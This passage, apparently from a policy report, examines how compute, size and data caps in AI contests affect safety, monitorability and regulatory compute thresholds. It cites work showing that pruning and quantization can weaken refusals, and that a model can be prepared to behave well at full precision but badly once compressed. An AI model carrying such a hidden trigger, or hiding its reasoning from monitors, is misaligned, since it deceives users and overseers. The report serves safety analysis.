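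Light pruning may make models safer, so less compression is not always the safer choice. *Pruning for Protection* (Hasan, Rugina and Wang, 2024) found that removing a modest share of weights made several models better at refusing harmful requests, without much loss on ordinary tests.

What a developer removes from a model probably matters as much as how much they remove. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that refusals depended heavily on about 3% of a model's weights, which contributed little to its general ability. A developer who prunes by usefulness on one task could delete such weights without noticing. Nguyen and Trinh chose which parts of their model to keep partly by how much it used them on ARC puzzles, which never require a refusal. Frieder's entry used three-bit weights as well as pruning.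 These changes do no harm in a contest about coloured grids, but anyone who reused either model as a general assistant would need to test its safety again.

Safety tests on the uncompressed model may even be misleading. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) showed in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* that someone can prepare a model to behave well at full precision and badly once a user compresses it. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, restored much of the safety behaviour that quantization had damaged with a small amount of further training. Contest rules rarely give entrants a reason to do this, but organisers could cheaply provide one by requiring the compressed model each team submits to pass a safety test.

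Most of these studies measured refusals and similar behaviour in models that answer questions. An agent that works for hours also has to stay within its permissions and stop when told to, and it is much less clear how compression affects this.

### Efficiency and compute thresholds

Governments decide which AI developers to watch partly by how much computation they use to train their models. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Such a threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve. Gundlach and colleagues started from an estimate that training became about 2.5 times more efficient each year, on average, between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today could be matched in two and a half years with about a tenth as many.

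Regulators can lower the threshold or add other tests, and the AI Act lets the European Commission designate models below the threshold. But a lower threshold covers many more developers, most of whom may be doing nothing dangerous.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect lets more people reach a given level of ability. The performance effect lets everyone do more with the computation they already have. Suppose a large company can afford 10²⁶ operations and a small team 10²³. If methods become ten times as efficient, the team can build what used to take 10²⁴ operations, and the company can build what would have taken 10²⁷. The company stays ahead, so it will usually discover a dangerous ability first, which gives governments some time to prepare before others catch up.

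But if an ability is dangerous at a fixed level, such as helping someone design a weapon, a small team that reaches that level is no less dangerous because the leading company is ahead. Pilz, Heim and Brown therefore recommend that governments use the time before small teams catch up to build defences, and that leading developers share information about what their models can do.

The cost of running a model has fallen even faster. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 now would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. The estimate covers using models, not training them, so it can't be applied directly to a training threshold. But the falling cost does affect attempts to track who is running powerful systems, because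 those systems need fewer chips.

Contests probably account for little of this. Even if Muon halves the computation that training needs, which is the most favourable estimate, the gain equals only about nine months of progress at the ordinary rate of 2.5-fold a year. Barnett's study of past innovations suggests that caps on computation would not stop such work.

A threshold could instead be based on what a model can do. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案* (2026) that Pachocki has proposed perplexity as a common measure for limiting AI development. Unlike a count of operations, perplexity would reflect gains from better methods. If Wang and colleagues are right about unwritten reasoning, limiting it would also help keep models monitorable. However, developers would have to measure perplexity on the same text, and someone would have to check their figures.

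### What outsiders can inspect

Efficiency can help oversight by letting more people take part. Few universities can run the largest models, and many companies do not show outsiders a model's full chain of thought. When OpenAI compared its models with others, it had to choose ones whose reasoning it could read in full, and two of the three it used were open-weight. The evidence that larger models control their chains of thought slightly better also comes from open-weight models.

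Tools can spread in the same way. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tool has public code, and anyone can try it online on an open-weight model. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of OpenAI's monitorability test data and the scoring code. A contest that requires entrants to publish small, cheap systems gives outsiders more systems to examine with such tools.

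Falling prices also make testing cheaper. Epoch AI reports that the cost of answering PhD-level science questions with 75% accuracy fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. Asking 10,000 such questions would have cost $3,000 at the first price and $4 at the second. At the lower price, a student can afford the repeated tests that show how often a rare failure occurs.

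The benefit depends on whether anyone can fix a problem once outsiders find it. A company can fix or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall downloaded weights, and users can train the safety behaviour out of them. Results from small models may also not hold for the large ones that matter most. Publication seems clearly worthwhile for a system that solves puzzles, but the balance is harder to judge for a system that needs little compute and has dangerous abilities.

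### Effects by type of cap

The table shows how the main types of cap relate to the four properties of a system and to society's ability to track powerful AI. Except in the cells on human supervision and proof checking, most of the evidence comes from work done outside contests. "Unknown" means no good measurement exists.

| Cap | Readable reasoning | Checkable output | Inspectable internals | Human supervision | Tracking by society |
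|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run-time compute | Hurts if tight: models are easier to monitor when they reason longer | Hurts if proofs count: checking a SAT proof can take longer than solving | Hurts: sparse networks cost far more to run | Unknown: no comparison of agents under loose and tight caps | Hurts: capable systems need fewer chips |
| Training compute | Unknown: weaker models do less unwritten reasoning, but the cap rewards methods that increase it | Unknown: no measurements | Hurts: sparse networks take 100 to 1,000 times as much training | Unknown: no measurements | Hurts: more ability fits below compute thresholds |
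| Model size or memory | Mixed: small models that reason at length are easier to monitor, but repeated layers leave no text | Unknown: no measurements | Unknown: fewer weights, but even a 70-million-parameter dense model resisted explanation | Hurts if entrants compress heavily: three-bit weights and heavy pruning damaged safety behaviour | Mixed: easier to run unnoticed, but easier for outsiders to test |
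| Training data | Unknown: no measurements | Unknown: no measurements | Unknown: no measurements | Unknown: no measurements | Unknown: entrants may use more computation on each word |
| Submissions | No direct effect: scores ignore readability | No direct effect: the cap doesn't require evidence | No direct effect: scores ignore internals | No direct effect: scores ignore supervision | No direct effect: entrants can still experiment privately |
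| Internet access | Helps: entrants use models whose full reasoning they can read | Unknown: no measurements | Helps: open weights allow inspection | Hurts: nobody can answer an agent's questions during a run | Mixed: open weights allow outside tests, but nobody can recall them |
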